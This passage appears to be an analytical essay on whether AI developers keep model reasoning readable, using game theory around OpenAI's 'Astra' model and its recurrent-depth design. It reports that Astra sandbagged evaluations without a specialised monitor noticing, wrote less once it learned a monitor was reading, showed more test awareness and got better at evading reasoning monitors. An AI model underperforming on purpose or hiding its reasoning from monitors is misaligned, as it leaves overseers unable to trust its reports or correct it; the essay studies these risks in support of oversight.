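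In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' poor performance on tests of how well they could control their reasoning as good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. It also found that this control declined with further training after pretraining. In Astra, however, control increased during reinforcement learning, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still investigating why.

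Some of the card's results are reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught it nearly every time. When a task really required reasoning, Astra also seemed unable to hide that reasoning inside innocent text. But it could deliberately do badly on a test without a specialised monitor noticing, and in one evaluation it wrote disproportionately little after merely learning that a monitor was reading.

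OpenAI justified the release mainly by Astra's better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. This evidence is weaker than it would have been for an earlier model because Astra is harder to monitor, and some of the drop might come from misconduct that the monitor missed. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.8 per cent.

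OpenAI promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It didn't say what the limit was, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, came close to it. Citing the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He sees no plan to reverse the trend, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both reasoning and actions.

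### Defection or a cautious step

The case that OpenAI defected starts with its motive. The Forum had advised developers to prefer designs that depend on written reasoning, but to save computing, OpenAI apparently chose one that depends on it less. Its rivals learned of this from an anonymous source two days before the release. A company that wanted to preserve the norm could have published the depth figure and its reasons first. Hashim describes critics who think any such step passes a point of no return, because the norm exists to ensure that nobody trades monitorability for performance.

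OpenAI's defenders can point to the wording of the advice, which favours architectures that require a chain of thought for long reasoning, and Astra still seems to have one. OpenAI also published test results that made its new model look worse, which a company trying to defect quietly would be unlikely to do. The company was "quite confident" that changes to the architecture didn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

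That last point covers only control over reasoning, which is one part of the loss. Astra also writes less and can do more without writing, and recurrent depth could well contribute to both. The system card doesn't specify how much of either comes from the architecture.

The evidence better fits the cautious reading, that OpenAI loosened the restriction but didn't abandon it. But the critics are right about the precedent, because a norm that forbids only complete opacity allows any number of small departures. If each new generation of models had twice the depth of the last, depth would increase 32-fold over five generations without any developer taking a more drastic step than the one OpenAI is accused of.

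Small departures also make retaliation awkward. If one developer doubled its depth and a rival responded by dropping its own restriction, the rival would appear to have ended the norm. If the rival did nothing, it would confirm that doubling was acceptable. The repeated game avoided this problem only because each developer had only two choices.

OpenAI's conduct looks most like a prisoner's dilemma with fairly low stakes. A company deciding whether to add a little recurrence to a commercial model probably thinks this one change adds very little danger, so even a modest saving is enough to justify it, whatever its rivals do. Pachocki's warning about a race suggests that he would still prefer everyone to hold back. The same company might face a stag hunt later, when a more opaque system could do far more damage, but by then it might have spent years building its models around recurrence.

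OpenAI's conduct would also fit a stag hunt in which it already suspected its rivals of using similar methods. Independent measurements of every leading model's depth would help separate the two explanations, because a developer in a stag hunt would have less reason to go further once it saw that the others had not.

### What rivals did next

The feared rush to copy Astra is hard to confirm or rule out. When Davies and Bearman audited disclosures in mid-October, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revealed no more about their architectures than OpenAI had. The audit left out Chinese developers, which had no part in writing either of the norm's two documents. A company that had added recurrence to its own models by then could have kept quiet about it, and had some reason to, since OpenAI drew intense criticism once its design became known.

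*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), says that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. That could mean adding other safeguards, which would be sensible if readable reasoning will become less reliable anyway. But those safeguards would also make the norm easier to give up, because the Forum prefers readable architectures only until other methods give similar insight.

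No joint commitment on architectures appears to have followed. In the same month as the Astra dispute, Redwood Research proposed that companies report the depth of their models, but it did not propose a limit on depth. The White House accord of 29 September covers safety controls and audits. The norm therefore ended the year with much the same content, plus one contested precedent.

### Losing readability without deciding to

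Models would probably have become harder to monitor even if every developer had refused to use recurrent depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at how different stages of development affect two warning signs: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

The first sign, a model's ability to work without writing its reasoning down, improves as *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining aims to reduce it. A developer that only improves its pretraining will therefore get models that need to write down less of their reasoning. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second sign, a model's control over its chain of thought.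 OpenAI calls the two signs imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

The forum post collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also calls for every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought.

Pachocki adds another cause, which is how people use the models. Early reasoning models thought privately and then answered. Current ones mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the reasoning they mean to leave untrained.

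In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee. They were solving harder problems without visible reasoning and had more control over what their reasoning showed. The institute thought other methods could not yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

These findings change the picture from OpenAI's earlier studies, in which monitorability stayed fairly steady through two large training runs. They also create a difficulty for the games, where a developer either restrains or defects and mutual restraint is safe. If reasoning becomes less informative while everyone keeps to the norm, mutual restraint carries a danger of its own, which can be called *p*₀. In the illustrative model, R is then (1 − *p*₀)/2, and mutual restraint is stable only if

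(1 − *p*₁) × *m*/(1 + *m*) ≤ (1 − *p*₀)/2.

Let *p*₁, the danger after one defection, stay at 20 per cent.

| Danger when both restrain (*p*₀) | Mutual restraint is stable up to |
|---|---|
| 0% | *m* = 1.67 |
| 5% | *m* = 1.46 |
| 10% | *m* = 1.29 |
| 15% | *m* = 1.13 |
| 20% | *m* = 1.00 |

At *m* = 1.4, two developers that trusted each other would keep the restriction if it removed all the danger, or all but 5 percentage points of it. Once the remaining danger reached 10 per cent, both would drop it because it no longer prevented enough harm to justify what they gave up by keeping it. They would do so even though neither had cheated and the gain from defecting was the same as before.

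Erosion of this kind also makes enforcement harder. Rivals already can't easily tell why a model's monitorability has fallen, and the developer may not know either, as OpenAI's continuing investigation of Astra shows. A grim trigger that responded to any fall in monitorability would end the agreement even if nobody had caused the fall deliberately.

A developer could offset some of the loss by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, which incurs the monitorability tax, or by doing less pretraining. Either way, it gives up some of the ordinary progress its rivals are still making, which is a much larger sacrifice than forgoing one kind of architecture. Developers who agree to keep reasoning readable are then also agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

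### Calls to pace the frontier

Developers were already asking for such an agreement in 2026, when several called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to jointly limit how quickly the most advanced AI improves. The most prominent call was Dario Amodei's September proposal for coordination among companies and between governments.

Pachocki made a similar appeal five days after the Astra story broke. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wanted to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into minimum requirements for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until those requirements existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

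The same essay shows why a company might not go first. Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly speeding up this research, at least in the short term, may not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively. Both statements are consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, and also with a stag hunt in which a player doesn't trust the others.

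His best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other people's AI. If he is right, a developer that restrains itself alone loses market position and may also be unable to protect anyone from the systems its rivals go on to build. That lowers S, the payoff for restraining alone, so a developer needs more confidence that its rivals will hold back before it does so itself.

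Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he gives no test for when it would be needed. Ten weeks after the essay, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement under its safety framework. This doesn't necessarily break the promise, since releasing a model is different from training a larger one. Anthropic promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported a pause only if every competitor paused too.

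All three companies therefore favour some joint limit, but none has accepted a definite one regardless of what its rivals do. This could be sincere, because in a stag hunt it is reasonable to wait for assurance that others will cooperate. It could also be an easy way for a developer in a prisoner's dilemma to appear responsible. An offer to accept a specific limit as soon as named rivals did the same would be a better test, because the company would have to honour it if they agreed.

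Such an offer would need a quantity that rivals can measure and compare, and perplexity is one candidate. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores for their pretrained models, and Anthropic has discussed the disadvantages of using loss, a closely related measure, to pace development. A ceiling on how well models may predict text would also slow the growth of reasoning without a chain of thought. But a developer could increase that kind of reasoning while staying under the ceiling by adding more recurrence, so the agreement would have to limit depth as well.
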